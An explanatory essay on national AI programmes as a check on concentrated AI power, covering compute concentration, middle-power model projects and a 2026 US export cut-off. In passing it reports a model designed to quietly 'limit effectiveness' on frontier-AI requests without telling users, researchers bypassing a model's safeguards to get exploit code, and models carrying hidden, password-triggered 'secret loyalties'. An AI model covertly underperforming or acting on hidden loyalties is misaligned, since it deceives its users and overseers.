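# National AI models as a check on concentrated AI power

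## Who builds advanced AI, and what other governments are building

General-purpose AI models are programs that answer questions, translate, reason through problems and write software. The most capable at any given time are called frontier models, and a handful of companies in the United States and China build them. Many other governments now own, fund or favour their own model developers, partly to prevent any single company or state from controlling the technology. Some analysts think this spreads power, while others think it wastes public money or even makes an AI disaster more likely.

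The worry behind these efforts is concentration of power, where one actor or a very small group can use AI to override everyone else's objections. A national developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models and that a state owns, funds or deliberately favours. Outside the two leading countries, most national developers are in middle powers, which are states with substantial economic or diplomatic weight but no developer at the frontier. In practice, this includes every state of that weight except the United States and China.

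### What a frontier model takes

A developer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting a network's numbers, called parameters, until the network predicts its training text well. Further training then rewards correct or useful answers. This process takes many thousands of specialised chips, wired together and running for weeks or months. Running the finished model also takes chips, because every answer requires computation. A country that was given a frontier model would therefore still need data centres to serve it to its ministries and firms. "Compute" is the field's term for the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models.

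*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading system in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts. Spending has climbed since. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will spend roughly $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for China's major players. India's entire national AI programme costs about $1.2 billion.

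*Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection from the research institute Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. The American share is still growing, and was 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch data cited by the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. In May 2025, Epoch put China's share at 15%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figure and puts the European Union's share at 5%. China's share may not have fallen since then, because the older figure is based on a count of clusters on the ground, while the newer one is based on chip deliveries inferred from customs records.

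China's total is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that chips worth 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the common unit) reached China illegally through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, attempts a full count and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. ChinaTalk also counts chips that Chinese firms use remotely in other countries. Even this more generous count would put China a distant second, with about 16% of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

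A chip's location doesn't determine who controls its use, since customers can rent computing power from other countries. AI compute is even more concentrated by ownership than by location. Epoch AI estimates that the same five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It puts the share held by Chinese companies at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. All other owners, including smaller American firms, held the remaining share of about a quarter.

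Much of this hardware is not used to train frontier models. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the top developers. But the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute at the frontier, according to a chart by the commentator Dror Poleg based on Epoch's database of notable models. Middle powers have chips, then, but aren't training frontier models with them. Abecassis and colleagues argue that if these countries pooled their existing and planned chips, they could probably train a frontier model within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would take much more investment.

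Every buyer also depends on the same factories. Stanford HAI notes that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. This makes chip manufacturing a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them can halt the rest of the chain.

Talent is spread more evenly, at least by where researchers come from. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as people who come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a Canadian who has spent fifteen years at a Californian company. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's digest that reproduces figures from the Economist, sorts top researchers by where they work, and the United States and China lead on that measure. This is why the *Blueprint* suggests calling researchers home. Data is probably the least scarce ingredient. Most of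 what trains frontier models is already public, and middle powers could add material from specialised fields and text in languages that the leading developers have neglected.

### What other governments are building

More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), but only a handful have backed theirs with dedicated computing. The usual slogan is "sovereign AI". Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) applies the term to any strategy that lets a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. That definition is rather loose, so it helps to separate a state's ability to build AI, to run it and to govern it, in each case without another state's permission. A government can run an open-weight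 model (one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it) without being able to build anything similar. It can also regulate a foreign model that it can neither build nor run.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and write it as a weighted sum:

S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

Here D, C, M and N stand for a country's capacity, between 0 and 1, in data, compute, models and norms (how well the models fit local languages and values). The weights add up to 1 and reflect its government's priorities. Control over models gets an extra term, θ·D·C, so a country strong in both data and compute gains more control than its spending on models alone would buy. The formula is a reasonable aid for a ministry dividing a budget. But it has no term for anyone else's behaviour, so a state could score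 close to 1 and still be unable to stop a foreign government or company from doing as it pleases.

National AI programmes differ in who owns the developer and how public money reaches it. Saudi Arabia chose a state-owned company, Humain. Its sovereign wealth fund, PIF, keeps 51% and the oil company Aramco now holds 49%, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *PIF and Aramco Complete HUMAIN Deal to Expand Saudi Arabia's AI Capabilities*. Aramco is also investing about $2.6 billion in cash in 2026, and Humain plans to have 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. Humain's latest model, humain-m3, still relies on a foreign developer. Humain commissioned it from the Chinese company MiniMax, which based it on MiniMax's M3 series and trained it on more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) of original Arabic text, as El Balad's *هيوماين السعودية تطلق نموذج الذكاء الاصطناعي humain-m3 المتخصص في اللغة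 العربية* reports.

France favours a private champion, Mistral, and Cohere and Aleph Alpha have a similar place in Canada and Germany. Chatham House observes that Mistral criticises the "religious" obsession with human-level AI while advertising itself as a frontier company. Britain has a newer candidate in Cosine, which is developing what techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government* describes as the country's first sovereign frontier model, with government support. (The description comes from a trade body's page about Cosine's commercial partner, so "frontier" is a hope at this stage.)

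South Korea's government launched a contest to build national AI models in June 2025 and picked five teams, with a target of at least 95% of the performance of the leading frontier models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Each stage eliminates teams. In August 2026 the science ministry kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage and cut Motif Technologies, a startup that had done well on global benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). Motif could be cut despite those results because benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, while experts and users awarded the other 60 (OhmyNews, *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*). By the end of September the government was reviewing whether to hold the final round and considering a separate project aimed at the frontier. The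 science minister said the contest would continue and that Korea should pursue both projects.

India subsidises many small efforts. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of Rs 10,372 crore, with about 44% for shared computing and 19% for models, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. The newest results, from November 2026, are EKA-1, which handles more than 100 human languages as well as programming languages, and two smaller models named Dhīr. EKA-1 has 26 billion parameters, compared with 428 billion for humain-m3. Dhīr's developer trained both Dhīr models on Google's chips in Google's cloud. The government concedes that its shared computing also uses globally sourced processors.

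Switzerland and Singapore have public research models. Switzerland's Apertus is fully open so that outsiders can audit it. SEA-LION, from the government-backed programme AI Singapore, is designed for the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia.

| Programme | Owner | Public money or hardware | Latest model | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | PIF 51%, Aramco 49% | About $2.6 billion in cash from Aramco in 2026 | humain-m3 (September 2026) | Close the gap in Arabic; build a national AI industry |
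| Mistral (France) | Private investors | — | — | A European alternative to foreign providers |
| Cosine (United Kingdom) | Private company | Government support | In development | Government control over sensitive uses |
| National model contest (South Korea) | Private firms leading the teams | About 768 Nvidia B200 chips in early 2026, rising to about 1,000 | K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2, Solar Open 2 (2026) | National security and economic sovereignty |
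| IndiaAI Mission (India) | Government programme; private firms build the models | Rs 10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) | EKA-1, Dhīr 2B and 5B (November 2026) | Local languages, public services, less foreign reliance |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Public research institutions | — | Apertus | An auditable, multilingual public model |
| SEA-LION (Singapore) | AI Singapore | — | SEA-LION series | Better grasp of regional languages and cultures |

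### What governments want, and the narrower claim

Language and industry account for much of this. Chatham House describes Indonesia's Sahabat-AI as a response to the country's many languages, and Japan's programme as partly a response to a shrinking workforce. Security is a concern nearly everywhere. Canada, for instance, worries about the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities compel American companies to hand over data that they store abroad. Independence has become a more pressing motive since June 2026, when foreigners lost access to some of the best American models, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). South Korea's vice-minister for science cited export controls as a reason for independence when he announced the August results.

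Most of these aims have little to do with restraining anyone. SEA-LION succeeds if it handles Thai and Malay well, regardless of what OpenAI does. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, go further and argue that a smaller, adapted model can serve an institution better than a frontier one once trust, cost and legal compliance count alongside capability. Much of this conclusion follows from the weights they choose (65% for trust and compliance in their example of a regulated European bank) and from their assumption that trust falls as models grow. Even if they are right, giving the bank a more suitable model leaves the leading developer as powerful as before.

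The narrower claim is that having many developers keeps power dispersed. Ministers seldom say this directly, but the Korean vice-minister came close in August when he presented his country as a growing alternative to the United States and China, according to 聯合新聞網's *韓國自主AI模型3團隊晉級 拚美中以外替代選項*. Chatham House finds that only those two states seek to dominate the frontier. That seems right, although Korea's 95% target shows that at least one middle power wants to be close behind them.

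### Three forms of check

A check is anything that lets one actor block another's use of power or make it harder or riskier. States rarely block each other outright, so most of the argument is about the second kind of check.

One form of check is having an alternative to switch to. If a foreign supplier raises its prices or cuts a country off, that country's hospitals and ministries can move to a substitute. The most the supplier can extract is then roughly the difference between what its model is worth to them and what the substitute is worth. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, call the gap in usefulness between the best systems and the open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". A trailing model, meaning one measurably less capable than the frontier at the same date, is a decent fallback only while this premium is small. A country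 does not have to build the fallback itself, since an open-weight Chinese model on a Korean server would do for many purposes.

A government's threat to switch AI suppliers gives it bargaining power before it switches. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) notes that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while it pursues major American technology partnerships. Whether or not Riyadh intends this as a threat, American suppliers can see that it has an alternative. But the worse a supplier knows the alternative to be, the less seriously it will take the threat.

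A country can also gain leverage by being able to deny the other side something it needs, which doesn't require a model. Taiwan has this leverage because frontier developers need chips from its factories, but none of them needs a less advanced model from Riyadh or Seoul. National developers therefore add little to this kind of leverage directly, and their value as a check rests mostly on switching and bargaining.

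The four strategies Chatham House recommends to middle powers fit this scheme fairly well. Specialising in one part of the supply chain builds the power to deny. Hedging across suppliers from several countries preserves alternatives. Countries that share sovereignty have more bargaining power. Aligning with a superpower mostly gives up the check in return for access, as the United Arab Emirates has arguably done by hosting a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI.

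There are four competing views on what governments should do. Some people want many national developers because they think more independent developers would make it less likely that one company or state dominates. Others want to limit the number because they fear proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors. They see each new developer as another place where misuse (people using AI to do serious harm, such as cyberattacks) or misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) could begin. A third group wants middle powers to buy access to the best foreign models and spend what they save on putting those models to use. A fourth group, including Abecassis and colleagues, wants several countries to build one frontier developer together, since none of them can afford to do so alone.

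## Two dangers: one dominant company and one dominant state

People who want national models have two different fears. The first is corporate monopoly, in which a single company supplies most of the world's advanced AI and sets prices and terms alone. Its customers mostly risk paying too much or accepting conditions they dislike, because the company makes its money by selling to them. The second is superpower hegemony, in which a single government decides which countries may use advanced AI at all. Foreign users then risk losing access entirely, because the government earns little from foreign sales and may have security reasons to stop them. A national model that protects a country from the company may give it no protection from the government.

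### How one company could dominate

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so the average cost per user falls as the number of users grows. If training costs F and serving each user costs c, the average cost for n users is c + F/n. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion on training (an invented figure), and one has 500 million users while the other has 50 million. The larger developer needs $20 from each user to recover its training costs, and the smaller one needs $200. The larger can undercut its rival and still have more to spend on its next model, which will also cost more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the cost of keeping up with the frontier multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 every year.

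Owning data centres also gives a company power over rivals that rent them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, also sell Anthropic's Claude models through their clouds. A cloud owner with its own models could charge a rival developer more for chips or promote its own models first. A national developer renting from the same cloud would face the same risks.

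Lock-in also lets a supplier charge more. An organisation that adopts a model builds software around it, tests that software and trains its staff, and would have to redo much of this to switch. Suppose a hospital values its current model at 100 a year and a substitute at 80, and switching would cost it 30. The supplier can charge 50 more than the substitute's price before the hospital gains by leaving, with 20 of that due to the better model and 30 due to the cost of switching.

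So far these forces have produced a small group of rivals and no single winner. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a leaked Google memo from 2023 that said AI developers had "no moat", meaning nothing that would stop a competitor from overtaking them. Recent releases fit that description. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. By late June, OpenAI claimed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that its new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while producing about a third as much output. Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. But the rivalry depends on investors tolerating heavy debts, and the group could shrink quickly if they stopped.

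A company can impose its terms and values without being a monopolist. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in its safety documentation that the model would recognise requests about building frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Willison, a software developer, would have preferred Anthropic to drop the limits altogether. A national developer that used Claude to write its training code could have unknowingly received worse help with building a competing model.

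Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts at misuse, and it deliberately sets its filters to block some harmless requests along with dangerous ones. There are decent reasons for both policies, but a foreign ministry that disagrees with them can only complain or leave, and lock-in makes leaving difficult.

### How one government controls every foreign user

A government needs authority only over the developer to stop foreigners from using a hosted model, because every request goes to servers the developer controls. By contrast, a tractor or a downloaded open-weight model keeps working after relations between countries worsen.

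The United States used this power through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issues these letters. S&P Global (2026) reported that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress the agency doesn't need the State, Defense and Energy departments to approve them, although those departments review ordinary licence applications. The Commerce Department can therefore impose a licence requirement quickly and on its own.

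### The June 2026 cut-off

The episode began on June 2, when Anthropic expanded access to Mythos Preview. In April it had given the model to about 50 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. The countries included India, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. Winter-Levy's later Carnegie analysis, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), describes this as access for "governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries". Anthropic's announcement is more modest, offering access to selected organisations that first had to meet security requirements, and it included no agreement between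 states.

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released two newer models. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went on general sale.

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

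Lutnick's stated reason for the order was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order denied America's allies a capability that a Chinese company was still supplying. Kessler told Congress that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risk.

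On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as well as foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The organisations that regained access were American and run and defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day, but only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Bloomberg counted 20, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*.

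Winter-Levy writes that the government "barred" OpenAI from a public release. OpenAI says it limited the launch at the government's request, and it objected to making such limits the long-term default. No letter like Anthropic's has come to light in OpenAI's case, so "barred" probably overstates the legal position, though it may roughly describe what happened in practice. Kessler later said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for new models.

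On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, and the government later lifted the limits on GPT-5.6.

| Who lost access | To what | For how long | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users everywhere, Americans included | Fable 5 (older Claude models still worked) | June 12 to July 1 | One US customer sued, then dropped the case |
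| US infrastructure organisations that the government approved | Mythos 5 | June 12 to June 26 | Exemption by the Commerce Department |
| Other Mythos 5 partners | Mythos 5 | June 12 to about July 1 | None beyond waiting |
| Everyone outside OpenAI's preview | GPT-5.6, which they had not yet received | From June 26 until the wider release | None beyond waiting |

Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. But the damage was fairly small. Customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time for a hospital or power company to come to depend on it. Lutnick's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so the foreign organisations added on June 2 could probably still use the older Mythos Preview. Woodward and Rogoyski call the danger "prospective", since most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic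 security failings. The same order would do more damage if it came two years into a national health service's contract.

Foreign users were also lucky that Anthropic couldn't separate them from Americans. Americans lost Fable 5 too, and they could fight the order through Congress and the courts. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could cut off only foreigners under the next order. Americans would keep their access, so foreigners would lose their most useful allies in opposing it.

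### How the dangers interact

Competition among American companies helps with the danger of one dominant company, because rivals restrain each other's prices and terms. It does little about the danger of one dominant state, because those companies answer to the same Commerce Secretary. A French bank that lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 and hoped to move to OpenAI's newest model would have found two weeks later that Washington was limiting that model too.

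Competition can even make the government stronger. In February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the punishment, as Huamani reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Officials lose less by punishing one supplier when another is ready to replace it. A monopolist would have been harder to replace and so harder to bully, although few people would want a monopoly for that reason.

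The two dangers merge if a state absorbs its AI companies. The same officials would then decide what the models cost, what values they are given and which countries can use them, and no independent company would be left to refuse an order or challenge it in court. The United States is a long way from this, but after the June episode Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, provide staff to work alongside official testers and set aside a significant share of computing power for government research. These are sensible safety measures, but they also give officials more influence over what the company releases and to whom.

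### What else restrains a dominant company

Competition law lets a country deal with a dominant company directly, without having to train a model. Authorities can block a merger, forbid a cloud owner from favouring its own models, or make suppliers help customers move their data to a competitor. A middle power can apply its own law to any company that sells in its market, and the European Union has particularly strong powers of this kind.

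Competition law is slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge didn't rule against the company until August 2024. A case of that length would outlast several generations of AI models. Competition law also does not protect against the second danger, a dominant state. If American authorities split a dominant developer into four companies, foreigners would have more choice of supplier, but the US government could still cut them off from all four.

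A public option is a service that a government offers alongside private ones, such as a public broadcaster that competes with commercial channels. In AI, this could mean public data centres and a model that people can use at cost, under terms the public can inspect. It works faster than a lawsuit because customers can switch as soon as the service is good enough. The government can host an open-weight model instead of training its own. Public institutions could also train the model themselves, and Switzerland's Apertus comes close to this.

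Whether a public model guards against both dangers depends on who runs it. A model built by the US government for Americans would put pressure on private companies' prices, but it would also give that government one more model under its direct control. Canada would gain a fallback against both an expensive supplier and an order from the US government if it hosted an open-weight model on its own machines.

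A foreign national model looks like an expensive way to restrain a company compared with these remedies. It lowers prices only where customers see it as a substitute, whereas competition law can forbid abuses even without a substitute. A national model gives more control over built-in values, because its developer chooses what the model refuses and which languages it handles well. But a country can get part of that benefit by adapting an open-weight model, and most of the price benefit by letting in several foreign suppliers.

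### What else restrains a dominant state

American courts offer some protection, mainly to Americans. Anthropic challenged its blacklisting and won in late August, about six months after the designation. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the administrative record offered in defence of the measures "slim". The government will probably contest the ruling, and a related case is pending in Washington. So a court can stop a government from punishing a developer, but a company with 90 minutes to comply might have to wait six months for a ruling.

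The June order had serious legal weaknesses. US export rules control the "release" of technology to foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable users send a question and receive an answer without seeing the model's parameters or source code. The government's best reply is that access is perhaps still release, because answers can carry a model's abilities abroad through distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a huge number of another model's answers. But distillation looks similar to a case the rules already exempt. They allow the release of object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, to foreigners inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

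Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote access to software as outside its authority. A bill before Congress would have given BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

No judge has settled the question. Legion, a Californian legal software company with developers in Canada, sued over the order on June 23 (CNA, *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*). It dropped the case once the government rescinded the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). The government could therefore make the same argument again. It could also once again issue an order and withdraw it before a court can rule.

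Congress acted faster but less forcefully. On June 18 four members sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the legally required consultation process and whether unrestricted models had the same capabilities. They argued on the basis of American competitiveness and national security, and did not mention what allies had lost. Foreign users benefited from the pressure only because their interests happened to match those of American businesses.

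An access treaty would give foreigners their own claim to access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated access guarantees for small and middle powers. A useful treaty might require several months' notice before a cut-off and let customers keep using their current version in the meantime. It could also list allied hospitals, banks and power companies that would keep access during an emergency. Officials can write such a list, since they produced one for American organisations in two weeks for Lutnick's exemption of June 26.

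Trade agreements usually let a government set aside its promises on national security grounds, which Lutnick cited for the June order. A treaty with a broad security exception would therefore not have stopped the order. A treaty with a narrower exception would bind Washington only if breaking it would hurt the United States, which depends on what the other countries could withhold in return.

The argument for a national model is strongest here. A country that can run its own model doesn't depend on a foreign court, legislature or treaty partner to keep it working. That model may be much worse than Fable 5, but it would still have been available on the evening of June 12. The same is true of an open-weight model already stored on local machines, so the benefit comes from control over running AI and only partly from the ability to build it.

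### Can one programme serve both aims?

A government worried only about a dominant company could reasonably put its model on a rival American company's cloud. If Microsoft were the company it feared, a model hosted by Amazon would give customers an alternative. The same model would offer little protection against an order from the US government, because Amazon must obey US law wherever its data centres are. An American cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt may satisfy a rule about where data is stored, but the US government can still give the company orders.

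The risk of losing access to a cloud provider depends partly on whether a programme needs the cloud to train its model or to run it. The developer of India's Dhīr models, for instance, relied on Google's cloud for training. If it keeps copies of the finished parameters and has other machines to run them on, losing Google would delay the next version, but the current one would keep working. A model that runs only on an American cloud would stop at once if it lost access. Either arrangement can be called "sovereign", so buyers should ask who could shut the model down immediately.

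Moving everything into a locally owned data centre reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the country still needs imported chips. New US rules make this harder for some countries. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced controls on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. The obligations extend to companies outside the United States that already hold the chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The controls mainly target data centres serving Chinese companies, not, for example, a Brazilian ministry training a model for its own schools.

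The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It exempts qualifying users headquartered in the United States, so an American cloud company may find it easier to equip a data centre in São Paulo than a Brazilian developer would. That pushes these countries towards American clouds and makes them more dependent on a few companies and on the US government, which regulates those companies.

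Switching from one superpower's AI to another's doesn't solve the problem either. Saudi Arabia's humain-m3 gives the kingdom some protection against an American cut-off, but a Chinese company built it, and Humain may need that company again for the next version.

A national programme meant to guard against a dominant foreign state can create a small monopoly at home. If a government names one national champion and tells ministries to buy from it, the ministries are safer from US government pressure but face a single supplier that sets the price and the terms. Publishing the model's parameters would largely avoid this, because any local company with suitable hardware could then offer the same model and customers could switch between hosts. A programme can guard against both dangers if its model is open, several local companies host it, and no foreign company controls the machines. Few current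 national programmes come close to meeting all three conditions.

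## The case for many national developers

A well-designed national programme mainly protects the country that pays for it. Supporters of many national developers go further and argue that if enough countries have their own developers, no company or government can dominate AI, and even countries without one are safer.

In Aventine's *The Fight to Keep AI from Becoming a Two-Nation Technology* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, calls on countries to ensure that power over AI "is not concentrated in a few hands". He was responding to Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who had warned middle powers at Davos, "If we're not at the table, we're on the menu." In *Capability club*, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, considers a country's own models a more secure route to AI than a special relationship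 with the United States, because the US used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain, a close ally.

Some critics accept the logic but dispute the premises. One of them, the Carnegie scholar Anton Leicht, writes in *The Moonshot* that if frontier systems come to threaten the state's monopoly on violence, a country without such a system is "at the mercy of those who build, own, and control them". He thinks close followers might be good enough, or the United States might prove reliable, though he admits the evidence increasingly favours the worst case.

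Someone who trusts the current American government can still accept this argument. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, worried that one democracy might control the most advanced systems and then stop being a democracy. Nobody can predict which government or company will abuse its power, so he would rather have several of comparable strength.

### How rivals restrain each other

Only people who can build AI systems can spot what is wrong with one. A developer could give its model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden bias towards the developer or some small group. The model might slant its advice, or obey a password that only the group knows. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It argues that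 competitors have both the expertise and the incentive to expose such malpractice.

A competitor can buy access to a model, test it heavily and publish the results. Amazon's researchers did something similar when they bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June, although Amazon also sells Claude and so wasn't purely a rival. But testers who see only a model's answers could easily miss a loyalty that one rare phrase activates. A French competitor would have less reason than an American one to keep quiet about its findings if Washington asked it to. It would also have a commercial reason to exaggerate, so someone would need to check its accusations.

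Competition also forces developers to sell models they might otherwise keep for themselves. Suppose a developer's best model is worth 100 to a customer and its closest rival's is worth 90. At similar prices, the developer must offer a model worth more than 90 to win the customer. If the rival's model is worth only 40, the developer can sell a version worth 50 and keep its best one. Hadshar and Davidson expect future systems to be so much more useful than chatbots that people without access would lose much of their power to shape their own lives.

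A national developer helps with this kind of access only if it improves the best available alternative. In the example, a Korean model worth 30 changes nothing in normal times but matters in a cut-off like the one in June, when it could be the best model left. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* extends the idea to bargaining between governments, suggesting that India, France and Japan could build credible AI together and then win better terms from Washington by threatening to switch.

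Some capabilities are far more dangerous when only one actor has them. If a single actor can break into almost any computer, everyone else is defenceless, but if five can, each can use the same skill to find its own weak points, and an attacker has to fear retaliation. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* therefore recommends spreading powerful capabilities among several holders, though it warns that wide distribution has its own risks. Hadshar and Davidson add that a government has limited attention. There is only one US president, so a single project would probably work more closely with the White House than any of five would, making the project and the White House less independent of each other.

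Having several developers can also keep a failure at one from becoming total. Suppose each developer has an independent 10% chance (an invented figure) of being captured by a would-be autocrat. The chance that every developer is captured is 10% if there is only one, but 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵) if there are five. However, the chance that at least one is captured rises from 10% to about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Five developers are therefore safer than one only if the rest can contain a captured one. Bengio thinks they could, provided that they have comparable AI. People who expect a single rogue system to be unstoppable will care much more about the 41% chance that at least one developer is captured.

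Finally, different societies can keep different values in their systems. A single developer would decide for everybody what its model refuses to discuss and which opinions it treats as neutral. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* that sovereign AI efforts aim for systems that reflect national or regional priorities. Hadshar and Davidson hope more broadly for a world where many groups have enough power to explore different kinds of future. National ownership doesn't guarantee this variety. Saudi Arabia's humain-m3 started from a Chinese model, and further training on Arabic text may leave many of the original model's values in place.

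### One Western project or several

Some people have proposed that Western countries merge their AGI projects into one, or close all but the leading one. Hadshar and Davidson describe what would change if this happened.

| | If Western projects merged | Why the effect is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | Probably less of it | Regulation could also slow competing companies, and companies sometimes compete on safety |
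| Racing with China | More or less of it | Pooled chips might lengthen the American lead, but bureaucracy might shorten it and China might centralise too |
| Theft of models | Harder, but with a bigger prize | The US government could protect several projects as well as one |
| Concentration of power | More of it | Good design could limit the increase |

The row on China rests on the argument that speeding up American development early could reduce racing later, because a country with a large lead can slow down when its systems become dangerous without being overtaken. Merging developers would help only if it lengthened the American lead. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would, because China would probably respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the American models.

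They conclude that merging is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They also call their note rough and the overall question "very unclear", and they say readers shouldn't feel very confident that merging would be good. A merged project could have rules that limit its powers, or an obligation to let many companies adapt and sell its models. But both would depend on policy, and a project with enormous power could ignore them. Companies with competitors have to sell good products to survive, and that need is harder to ignore than a rule.

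Hadshar and Davidson list several ways they could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project could keep its models from being stolen, or regulation might fail to restrain competing companies. Their view of AI takeover matters most. They put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and they haven't modelled how that risk trades off against the risk of concentrated power.

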